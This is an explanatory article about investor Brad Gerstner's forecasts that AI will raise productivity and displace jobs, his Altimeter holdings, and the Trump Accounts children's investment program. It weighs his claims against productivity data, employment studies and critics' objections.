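# Brad Gerstner on AI, productivity, jobs and giving Americans a stake in the gains

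## Brad Gerstner, his AI investments and the Trump Accounts law

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor and the founder of Altimeter Capital, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups and listed companies. He co-hosts BG2, a podcast on technology and markets that he started with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, and is a frequent guest on the business channel CNBC and on All-In, a podcast by four other technology investors. His best-known work outside finance is Invest America, a campaign for a government-seeded investment account for every American newborn. Congress passed a version of it in July 2025, and the accounts are now called Trump Accounts. According to a biography from the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, Gerstner wrote the original bill.

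Gerstner expects AI to make the economy far more productive and many people to lose their jobs. His main remedy for the job losses is for people to own shares in American companies from birth. Productivity means output per hour worked, which is different from AI companies' revenue. Those companies charge for use of their models by the token, a unit of text, and token sales can multiply while output per hour across the economy hardly changes. Part of the productivity gain he expects would come from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing software. Job displacement means that machines take over work that people did, whether companies lay people off or hire fewer of them. In 2023 he warned that AI would displace more labour than anything before it.

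### From Indiana to Altimeter

Gerstner, who is 55, grew up in the small town of Syracuse, Indiana, according to *Hoosier native Brad Gerstner is the architect of Trump Accounts* (Gerber, 2026). In late 2024 he described his father's business on a podcast of the Hoover Institution (2024), a think tank at Stanford. His father managed a company that made car parts. In 1977 a larger corporation bought it and laid off many of the men. His father felt responsible for them, so he started his own firm and hired them back. Cheap Japanese cars, 13 percent inflation and 13 percent interest rates put the new firm out of business. His mother was working two jobs, and in 1985 she bought the family an early IBM personal computer in instalments taken from her pay.

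Gerstner lived through the decline of Midwestern manufacturing and came away blaming taxes, inflation and government. He saw the computer as his way out. His interviewer, Jon Hartley, remarked that many others who lived through the decline came away angry at markets and technology. Gerstner read Adam Smith and Milton Friedman at school. In the 1990s he came to Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new technology ruins old firms and growth results. Gerstner told Hartley that society should embrace this process, not fear it. He has also applied the idea to company staffing. In 2022 he wrote an open letter urging Meta, the owner of Facebook, to cut staff. He spoke approvingly of the company's later fall from 87,000 employees to 62,000, saying it became faster and better as well as cheaper to run.

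Before becoming an investor, Gerstner went to law school, served a term as Indiana's deputy secretary of state and attended Harvard Business School. He founded Altimeter in 2008, during the financial crisis. The first stock he bought for its public fund was the travel site Priceline, at $45 a share. By the time of the interview, it was above $4,000.

### What Altimeter owns

Large American investment managers must file a 13F, a quarterly list of their US-listed shares, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Altimeter's 13F for September 30, 2026 totaled $10.3 billion, according to Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings*. The chipmaker Nvidia made up 22.2 percent of that, with about 10 million shares worth $2.29 billion. Meta was next at 11.9 percent, followed by Cerebras, another AI chipmaker, at 9.8 percent.

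On June 30, Altimeter held 1.78 million shares of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, worth $304 million, according to Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*. SpaceX was not among Altimeter's ten largest holdings three months later, but the smallest of those was worth $512 million, so Altimeter may have kept the stake or sold it.

A 13F leaves out private companies, so it did not include Anthropic, which was still private in September. Altimeter was one of four firms leading a May 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $900 billion, The Information (2026) reported. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Three days earlier, Gerstner said Altimeter intended to put $5 billion into the offering and called the company a "cornerstone compounder", according to International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026). That would be more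 than a quarter of the $18.75 billion that Equibles lists as Altimeter's regulatory assets under management. Finanzen.net's *Silicon-Valley-Investor Gerstner* (2026) reported that he also likened Anthropic to the Google of 2005. The shares closed 17 percent up on their first day, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go*.

Altimeter has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. In *Mixed OpenAI Investor Signals*, Weinberg describes Gerstner as one of OpenAI chief Sam Altman's investors and recalls a podcast on which Altman got testy with him. The Milken Institute's biography of Gerstner lists OpenAI among his large, long-term positions.

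Gerstner profits when other people believe that AI will transform the economy, so his forecasts help the price of what he already holds. He praised Anthropic in the week it went public, six months after Altimeter had helped to lead its funding round, though as a buyer in the offering he also had some reason to want a low price. His gloomier prediction, that AI will replace a great deal of labour, also fits his portfolio because it implies that employers will pay a great deal for AI.

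Gerstner's AI investments are a good reason to give his confidence little weight as evidence, and to prefer figures from people who own less of the industry. They do not show that his forecasts are wrong, or that he invested before he believed them. Gerstner told Hartley that he looks for a "supercycle", his word for a technology wave that drives investment returns for a decade or more, and then buys the companies he expects to win. He thought that AI would be bigger than the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing combined. If that is how he works, his investments follow from his forecasts, and he loses money when a forecast is wrong, though his clients do too.

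The children's accounts raise a milder form of the same suspicion, since they put savings into American shares, including some that Altimeter owns. But the sums are too small to matter much. The accounts hold about $9 billion, far less than a thousandth of the value of the American stock market. Gerber reports that Gerstner has pledged up to $100 million to them, giving $250 to each child under five in Indiana who has an account.

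### How a Trump Account works

A Trump Account is a kind of individual retirement account (IRA), a tax-favoured way to save for old age, with special rules that apply during childhood. The fullest official statement of those rules is *Notice of intent to issue regulations* (2025), from the IRS, the federal tax agency. Any child with a Social Security number who will still be under 18 at the end of the year can have an account. The Treasury contributes $1,000 only for US citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and only if an adult requests it on IRS Form 4547 or through the official website.

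Other people can add money, under limits that depend on who pays.

| Source of the money | Limit | Counts towards the $5,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury seed deposit | $1,000, once | No |
| Governments and charities, giving to a whole class of children | None | No |
| A parent's employer | $2,500 a year | Yes |
| Parents, relatives, friends, the child | $5,000 a year, together with employer money | Yes |

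The $5,000 and $2,500 limits will rise with the cost of living after 2027. Until the year the child turns 18, the money can go only into mutual funds or exchange-traded funds that track an index of mainly American companies, such as the S&P 500. The funds may not use borrowed money to magnify returns, and they may charge at most 0.1 percent a year. *Trump rings opening bell for Trump Accounts* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Treasury chose a State Street fund that tracks the S&P 500 as the default.

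During those years, money can leave the account only for a transfer to another Trump Account or to a savings account for a disabled person, for the return of excess contributions, or if the child dies. Withdrawals can begin on January 1 of the year in which the child turns 18, so a child born on October 1, 2025 could first withdraw money in January 2043, at age 17. From then on, the rules of an ordinary IRA mostly apply. Parents get no tax deduction for their contributions, and the child owes no tax when withdrawing that part. The Treasury's $1,000, gifts from charities, employer contributions and investment growth count as taxable income on withdrawal. Before age 59½, the holder also owes an extra 10 percent tax, with exceptions that include higher education costs and a first home.

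Two claims that Gerstner or his co-hosts made in July 2026 conflict with these rules. One was that an account holder can withdraw only 25 percent at 18. The IRS sets out no such cap. An 18-year-old could withdraw the whole balance and pay the income tax and, unless an exception applies, the extra 10 percent. The error matters because a cap would keep three quarters of every account invested past 18, while the actual rules leave that decision to the account holder.

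The other claim, that charitable gifts count towards the $5,000 yearly limit, is wrong for gifts that a charity makes through the Treasury to a whole class of children, such as everyone born in certain years. The largest gift so far is of this kind. The computer magnate Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children. *Understanding Trump Accounts*, from the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes their gift as "qualified general contributions", the legal name for the exempt class. A family whose child receives the Dells' $250 can still add the full $5,000 that year.

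### From a 2020 sketch to 70 million accounts

Gerstner outlined the idea in 2020. By the time of the Hoover interview, he was running Invest America as a nonprofit and estimated that putting $1,000 in an account for each of the 3.7 million children born each year would cost $3.7 billion, or half that if Congress approved only $500 per child. He argued for the accounts then mostly as a way to preserve capitalism. Technology concentrates wealth, he said, because one founder can now serve three billion customers, and people who own none of that wealth may turn against the system that produced it. He called the accounts the "cheapest insurance policy in defense of free market capitalism". Hartley asked how a believer in limited government could support them, given that Democrats such as Senator Cory Booker had long proposed "baby bonds", publicly funded trusts for children. Gerstner replied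 that under his plan each family would hold title to its own account, and that relatives and employers could add to it.

He also argued that people save more once they have a little money growing, the poorest as well as the rich, but that few families open an investment account for a baby. He called this a "cold start problem" and wanted the government to solve it by opening the account and making the first deposit.

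Congress created the accounts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law of July 4, 2025. The law goes beyond Gerstner's plan by letting older children have accounts too. But he wanted the deposit for every newborn, every year, and Congress funded it only as a pilot for four years of births. The Treasury made the first deposits on July 4, 2026, paying $1,000 into the accounts of more than 500,000 children. Two days later, President Trump rang the stock market's opening bell in the Oval Office, with Gerstner among the guests. Trump thanked him for having "pushed everybody" and said that other people had the idea of putting the Trump name on the accounts, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Hosts a Trump Account Launch Event in the Oval Office* (2026).

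Adults had by then signed up more than 6 million children, of whom 1.4 million qualified for the $1,000. Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* that families put in nearly $125 million in that period and that 60 percent of the contributions were below $100. At the end of July there were 7 million accounts. Bramwell (2026) reported in *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 86 percent of participants came from families earning less than $200,000. That figure is weak evidence that the accounts were reaching poor children, since most American families earn less than $200,000.

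On October 1, the government automatically opened accounts for 60 million children. Greene (2026) reported in *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* that parents and guardians had opened about 10 million themselves, so nearly every American child with a Social Security number now has one. Deposits then totaled more than $4.5 billion: $2.6 billion from philanthropists, $1.3 billion from the Treasury and over $600 million from family and friends. Deposits had doubled by December 1, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026).

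Most of the 70 million accounts are empty. According to White House figures reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), some 27 million accounts hold the $9 billion, an average of about $330 each, and more than 40 million hold nothing. Family and friends had contributed a little over $1 billion. EconoTimes also cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, which would total $1.7 billion in federal money. The remaining $6 billion or so must have come from charities, employers and market gains, and the Dells' pledge alone would cover that amount.

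Those 1.7 million children are only about a quarter of those entitled to the deposit. Automatic enrolment does not trigger the payment. A parent must first claim the account and then request the money separately. In a September survey by the organisation Commonwealth, 55 percent of eligible parents had heard of the accounts and 5 percent had opened one. Maine's Alfond Grant, a college savings gift for newborns, similarly reached about 40 percent of children while parents had to opt in. Low take-up is also what one would expect from Gerstner's cold-start argument. The government has now opened an account for nearly every child, but it pays the first deposit, the part he expected to change how families save, only if a parent requests it.

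## Gerstner's case that AI will raise productivity and growth

A child's investment account pays off only if American companies keep growing, and Gerstner expects AI to make them grow faster. He has held that view since at least October 2023, when he called AI the next big supercycle on a podcast, but added that being early in a cycle is not always the right play (Lonsdale, *Brad Gerstner on the AI Supercycle & Restoring Faith in Capitalism*, 2023).

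### The supercycle argument

Gerstner sees AI as bringing together earlier technologies. He told the Hoover Institution that the internet provided the infrastructure, mobile phones made it available everywhere, and cloud computing made data available everywhere. He recalled a dinner around 2015 at which someone asked Bill Gates whether everything interesting had been done. Gates replied that "we haven't even started", and would not until computers moved from calculating to helping people think. Gerstner believes that moment has come. A search engine returned ten blue links, while a model gives an answer and an agent can solve the problem. He therefore ranks AI above the earlier supercycles combined, though he also expects "bubbly valuations" and many failed companies.

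He also draws on history, saying that the world had no growth for 2,000 years and that GDP has taken less and less time to double over the past 200. He gives much of the credit to limited government and free markets, which let people invent things and keep the proceeds. AI would be the next invention to shorten the doubling time.

Gerstner also thinks intelligence has the largest market of any product in history, because every firm can use it. He estimates that token prices are falling by about 90 percent a year and expects customers to use far more tokens as a result, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power.

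After a 90 percent price cut, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold, and triples only if use grows thirtyfold. In practice, some customers move to newer, more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls by less. The labs' revenue has soared, so demand has grown fast enough so far. But the paradox concerns spending and doesn't show that each extra token makes anyone more productive. Low prices also encourage people to use tokens on things of little value.

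The historical step is hard to defend for the United States since the Second World War. The table shows growth rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the federal agency that measures productivity, and adds how long output per hour would take to double at each rate.

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 percent | 33 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 percent | 47 |
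| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 percent | 33 |

Productivity has grown no faster since 2019 than it has on average since 1947. Personal computers, the internet, mobile phones and the cloud have not shortened the time productivity takes to double, though it might have lengthened without them. Productivity grew slowly from 2007 to 2019, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Gerstner told the Hoover Institution that technology companies' earnings had grown 15 percent a year over the previous 15 years, against 4 percent for the rest of the S&P 500. So the earlier supercycles he cites made investors a great deal of money, but their effect on national productivity is hard to see. AI may be different because it can do some of the work itself, but past supercycles are poor evidence that it will raise productivity growth.

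### From company gains to 4 percent growth

In an October 2025 episode of BG2 with Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief, Satya Nadella, Gerstner explained how the gains would reach the wider economy. He said companies that rework their procedures around agents will increase sales faster than they add staff. That difference is each company's productivity gain, and these gains add up to the productivity gain for the whole economy. People then invest the surplus in things that did not exist before, he said. He thought most companies had barely begun, perhaps "the first batter in the first inning" of a baseball game, and that many of the gains would start arriving over the next two to three years.

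Nadella gave the example of the manager of Microsoft's network operations, who deals with some 400 fibre operators around the world. She could not hire enough people to handle the maintenance, so she built agents to do it. If the agents do it well, the network grows without a matching rise in hours worked.

At the end of the episode, Gerstner said that "you can see 4% GDP growth on the horizon". He gave no date and no separate figure for productivity. Output grows at roughly the growth rate of productivity plus that of hours worked. Official statistics show that American businesses' output has grown 2.5 percent a year since late 2019, with productivity contributing 2.1 points and hours 0.4. If hours keep growing at that rate, 4 percent output growth would require productivity to grow about 3.6 percent a year, some 70 percent faster than it has since late 2019. If AI reduces the hours people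 work, productivity would have to grow even faster.

### Palihapitiya's objection

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and co-host of the All-In podcast, challenged Gerstner on the show in July 2026. Palihapitiya said that his firm's token costs were doubling every 45 days, for a productivity gain of at most 5 percent. He also said that earnings outside the biggest technology companies showed almost no lift from AI. He based the earnings claim on an AI model's answer, so it deserves little weight until someone reproduces it from company accounts.

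The claim about his own firm is better evidence, though it covers only one firm. If tokens cost 1 percent of payroll and the staff get 5 percent more done, the firm comes out ahead. But a bill that doubles every 45 days would grow from 1 percent of payroll to 5 percent in about 15 weeks, cancelling the gain. Over a year, it would grow more than 250-fold. No firm can keep that up for long, so either the gain has to grow or the firm has to limit its token use.

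Gerstner conceded that much of the spending is experimental and aimed at cutting costs. But he thought the revenue of the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable models, could grow three- to fivefold in a year. He also expected further breakthroughs.

He had some grounds for the revenue forecast. In April, Malik (2026) reported in *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner Says Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Could Triple In 2026* that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion within months. Gerstner thought it could reach $100 billion by the end of 2026.

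But a lab's revenue is a cost to its customers. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on tokens and nothing else about its business changes. The lab's sales rise by $1 million and the law firm's profit falls by the same amount. National output stays the same, because statisticians measure what a business produces as its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Productivity rises only if the law firm does more work, or the same work in fewer hours.

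Revenue is still some evidence of value, since companies seldom keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them. But the evidence is weaker because much of the spending, as Gerstner concedes, is experimental, and companies pay for an experiment before they know whether it works.

Gerstner complicated his reply further on CNBC in November 2026, when he said that Anthropic and OpenAI "will capture the lion's share of the economic value", according to Lange (2026), in *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment*. He compared AI with web search, where some 20 search engines faded and one company took nearly all the gains. He may have meant only the value that goes to AI companies, in which case their customers could gain a great deal, as people who search the web have. If he meant most of the value that AI creates anywhere, little would be left for the firms that buy the tokens, and one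 would expect flat earnings outside technology. The first reading is more plausible, because token prices that fall 90 percent a year suggest that competition is passing much of the gain on to customers. Lange also notes that Google, a third contender, has doubled its cloud revenue to $31 billion and has a billion users for its Gemini models.

### Adoption, profits and measured productivity

The broader surveys fit Palihapitiya's account better than Gerstner's. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing. Such limited use helps explain why the national figures have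 moved so little. It also leaves plenty of room for later gains if Gerstner is right that most companies have barely begun.

AI's effect so far could be small. As a rough calculation, suppose the quarter of businesses using AI do a quarter of the country's work, and each has gained Palihapitiya's 5 percent. That would be a one-time gain of 1.25 percent in national productivity. Spread over two years, it is about 0.6 percentage points a year, which normal swings in the quarterly figures could easily hide.

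Those swings are large. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is the pace Gerstner's 4 percent would need. But growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.1 percent, the same as the post-war average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In manufacturing, the quarterly rate was only 0.3 percent.

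Productivity has grown steadily since the pandemic, and weak hiring may be holding it back, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026). Average growth is higher than the previous cycle's 1.5 percent, but AI can explain at most part of the improvement, because the current average starts in late 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

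Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the AI boom won't show up in the productivity data until companies stop cutting costs and start building new things. This would help Gerstner's case, since he had conceded the cost-cutting and could say that the building comes next. But a company that produces as much as before in fewer hours has raised its productivity, even without a new product. If AI were cutting labour costs on a large scale without reducing output, the official figures ought to show it.

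### Growth from building data centres

AI is also already adding to GDP through investment. When a company builds a data centre, the construction and equipment count towards GDP even before the centre is used. Fortune (2026) reported in May that business investment added 1.48 percentage points to growth in one quarter, more than the 1.08 points from consumer spending, and that almost all private investment was tied to AI. AI investment adds less to American output than these figures suggest, because GDP subtracts imports and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Even so, Kotlikoff (2026), in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, describes AI as essentially the only thing driving American growth in recent years and expects it to account for more than half of net domestic investment by 2028.

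Gerstner's 4 percent may rest partly on this building boom. He gave the figure just after discussing data centres and trade deals, when he put big technology companies' planned investment at $4 trillion over four or five years. He reckoned that was about ten times the size of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation or the size of the economy. Such spending lifts growth only while it is rising. Once it levels off, growth depends on what companies manage to do with the data centres.

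Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, thinks the boom is a bubble. He calculates that technology investment accounts for 93 percent of American GDP growth, compared with a peak of 56 percent in the dot-com years, according to another May article in Fortune (2026). His figure shows how much the economy depends on construction, but not whether the investment will pay off. For some companies, that depends on a single customer. Oracle has nearly $130 billion of debt and a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, Fortune (2026) reported in August, so it needs OpenAI's revenue to keep growing.

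Gerstner shares some of this worry. In October 2026 he said the number one question in the market was whether AI revenue justifies the construction. He said revenue had shot up during the year, but he named rising interest rates and corporate borrowing for data centres as risks. He advised investors not to put too much of their money into AI shares.

### Forecasts and bottlenecks

Four percent is modest compared with what people at the labs predict. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4 percent through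 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

How bold Gerstner's prediction is depends on its timing, though. Elon Musk predicted in September that growth would reach about 4 percent in 2027, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) described that as far above any mainstream forecast. Gerstner's "on the horizon" could mean 2027, which would be similarly bold, or the mid-2030s, which would be fairly close to what Moll and Imas expect.

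Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, offers the best reason to expect an acceleration that the statistics do not yet show. He and his co-authors Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call it the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a major new technology first spends many hours on retraining and on redesigning its work. Statisticians count those hours but miss most of what they create, so measured productivity looks too low at first and rises later, when the effort starts to increase output. This fits Gerstner's claim that companies have only begun to rework their procedures. In the early years, however, the data look the same whether or not the technology will eventually raise productivity. In 2020 Brynjolfsson bet the more sceptical economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s. It has averaged 2.1 percent so far, so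 Brynjolfsson is ahead.

Charles Jones, also at Stanford, stresses bottlenecks. Most goods and services require many different tasks, and the tasks that are hardest to speed up limit how much can be produced. Suppose AI did half of all today's work instantly and at no cost, while the other half took as long as before. Output per hour would double and then stop rising. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of 4.7 percent a year. If AI did nine tenths of the work, output per hour would rise tenfold, or about 17 percent a year over the same period. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much work stays at human speed.

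The same arithmetic applies to Gerstner's figure. For AI alone to raise productivity 3.6 percent a year for 15 years, it would have to take over about 41 percent of today's working hours. GDP would grow as fast as he expects only if most of the people who now work those hours found other work.

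## What Gerstner expects to happen to jobs

In November 2023, Gerstner said on a podcast that AI would be "the largest displacement of human labor in the history of capitalism". According to Mollman (2023), in *Altimeter CEO Brad Gerstner warns AI will cause ‘the largest displacement’*, he expected companies to hire much more slowly than they had over the previous 20 years, and many people to feel angry and left out. He did not expect companies to lay off half their staff overnight. He said that "there are losers in the game of human progress". When cars replaced horses, the people who repaired horseshoes or built carriages went out of business and had to find other work.

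To displace more people than any earlier change in the history of capitalism, AI would have to exceed the shift out of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Gerstner gave no date by which this would happen, so nobody can yet say he was wrong. His claim that it would happen through slower hiring is easier to check.

### The company that stops hiring engineers

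Gerstner said that a company whose engineers become 50 percent more productive while its revenue grows 20 percent doesn't need to hire new engineers. If it starts with 100 engineers, a year later it has 1.2 times as much work and each engineer does 1.5 times as much, so it needs only 80. If the work keeps growing 20 percent a year but productivity rises no further, the company needs 100 engineers again about 2.2 years after the start. It then hires as fast as it did before AI, but it always has a third fewer engineers than it would have had without AI. If productivity kept rising 20 percent every year, the company would never need to hire for growth.

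A company that has 100 engineers and needs 80 could lay off 20 of them. In Gerstner's gentler version, it waits for people to leave on their own. If 10 percent of the engineers leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, after 17 months it will have about 86, the number it needs by then. Nobody is laid off, but the people it would otherwise have hired, many of them new graduates, miss out on those jobs.

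All of this assumes that engineering work grows in step with revenue. Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, rejected that assumption in 2023, saying that companies that become more productive do better and then hire more people to expand into new areas. In his view, people who expect such companies to shrink are assuming that they have no new ideas, which is untrue of most companies. In Gerstner's example, Huang is right if cheaper engineering leads the company to want at least 50 percent more of it than it otherwise would. At 50 percent more, the company would need 120 engineers after a year, as many as without AI.

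Huang's argument is close to the Jevons paradox. Gerstner applies the paradox to tokens, but in 2023 he did not expect companies to respond to cheaper engineering in the same way. He could be right about both, since companies might keep finding uses for tokens but run out of projects that need another engineer. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, applies the paradox to workers. He notes that the numbers of call centre employees and radiologists have held steady or grown as AI has spread (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*).

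### From displacement to net job gains

Gerstner has since sounded more cheerful. "Disruption is not destruction, it's evolution," he said in an undated Fox News interview, *Altimeter Capital CEO on AI impact*. Fox's summary refers to the Invest America Act, so the interview probably took place before Congress created the accounts under another name in July 2025.

In the October 2025 episode of BG2, Gerstner called himself an optimist and predicted "net job gains from all of this". He also said that companies' headcount would grow more slowly than their sales, the mechanism he described in 2023. He had just asked Satya Nadella whether AI helped explain why the largest technology companies had added so few jobs in three years of strong sales. Nadella replied that Microsoft would add staff again, but that each new employee would achieve more than before AI. Microsoft had 228,000 employees in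 June 2025, the same as a year earlier, although it had laid off at least 6,000 in between, according to PPC Land.

A technology can displace many workers and still create more jobs than it eliminates. A carriage maker who loses his trade is displaced even if car factories hire two people for each job lost. So Gerstner's emphasis has changed more than his view. In 2023 he was trying to win support for Invest America, partly by arguing that people who suffer from AI "need to experience some of the upside".

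Gerstner's prediction that new jobs will outnumber lost ones goes further than his 2023 remarks, and he gave little support for it beyond saying that people would invest the gains in things that did not exist before. Steve Case, who co-founded the internet company AOL, thinks AI will probably be a net negative for jobs (Gerut, 2026, *AOL cofounder Steve Case on AI*).

An example Gerstner gave in July 2026 shows why the losses could be large. An AI agent replaces a consultant who charges $200 an hour, at a cost of $15 in tokens. If the job took the consultant one hour, the customer saves $185, the AI lab earns $15 and the consultant loses $200. That is a productivity gain, and the customer can spend the savings on something else, which creates work for other people. But each dollar the lab earns replaces about $13 of the consultant's pay.

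Gerstner has predicted that Anthropic's yearly revenue could reach $100 billion. If a tenth of that came from replacing consultants on these terms, AI would do 667 million hours of their work a year, or the full-time work of about 330,000 people. That is many consultants but only about 0.2 percent of American workers. The number could be much lower, because customers also use tokens for work they would never have paid a person to do. On BG2, Nadella described AI coding as "more a substitute for wages" than a tool.

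Gerstner profits from this substitution. "We're major shareholders in both", he said of Anthropic and OpenAI on CNBC in November 2026, as Lange reported.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on his 2023 forecast comes from the payroll processor ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied ADP's records from American companies, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

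| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | up about 6 percent |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | up about 4 percent |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | down about 2 percent |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | down about 11 percent |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | up about 10 percent |

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

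Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the missing jobs came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and few came from extra layoffs or resignations. Gerstner predicted this in 2023. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their work. One possible reason for the fall in hiring of young people is that AI is better at textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, than at what people learn on the job.

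The 19 percent figure probably overstates how many jobs young people have lost. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a physiotherapist instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one. Both changes widen the gap between the two groups of occupations, although the graduate has a job. The 2 percent fall across all occupations better reflects how young people have done overall. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group.

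It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, which could mean that graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is replacing the kind of work graduates do. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and includes only firms that stayed in it throughout. But the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

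Studies from other countries give mixed results. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found a pattern in France close to the American one: since late 2022, companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations, with no visible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak economy or some other common cause. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites studies that found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out at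 the end of November that year, so AI is unlikely to explain any decline that began earlier in 2022.

Rogelberg reported that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, had found no significant change by May 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and even a sharp fall in their hiring barely changes the national mix of occupations. Graduates who settle for a different job also don't count as unemployed.

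Huang's view also has some support. Palihapitiya (2026), in *What AI spend does to headcount*, compares the Stanford study with one by Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy. Ramp found that over the two years after they began paying for AI, the firms that spent the most on it per employee averaged 12 percent more entry-level staff than similar firms that adopted it later.

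Both results can be true. Fast-growing firms have money for both AI and new staff, so the AI may not have caused the hiring. Firms that adopt AI may also take customers from rivals, which then hire fewer people. In that case the adopters would grow while total employment in the occupation fell. The Ramp result does show that firms can spend heavily on AI while hiring entry-level workers, a possibility that Gerstner's engineering example leaves out.

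### Layoffs, unemployment and other causes

Gerstner's forecast of slow hiring without mass layoffs does not fit the technology industry well. By late May 2026, technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025, Rogelberg reported. Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those that cited AI as a reason. The internet company Cloudflare cut a fifth of its staff after finding that AI agents could do those employees' tasks, according to Semafor (2026).

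These cuts are small relative to the whole economy. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend. But a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to take a job pouring concrete, and many of those construction jobs will last only as long as the building boom.

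The layoff count is also a weak test of Gerstner's forecast because it leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. Companies also have reasons to misreport why they cut jobs. The head of Scale AI, which supplies training data, said that many firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs. Senator Mark Warner said that chief executives were publicly playing down the cuts they were considering, according to Semafor's *CEOs, lawmakers, tech leaders diverge on AI workforce impacts* (2026). If both are right, the count includes some layoffs that AI didn't cause, and companies may cut more jobs than they have publicly suggested.

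Unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in February that far fewer immigrants were entering the workforce and that tariffs had raised companies' costs. Lower immigration helps explain the low unemployment, because when fewer people arrive to look for work, the economy can add almost no jobs without unemployment rising. Low unemployment therefore rules out sudden, widespread displacement, but it is compatible with the slow displacement Gerstner described.

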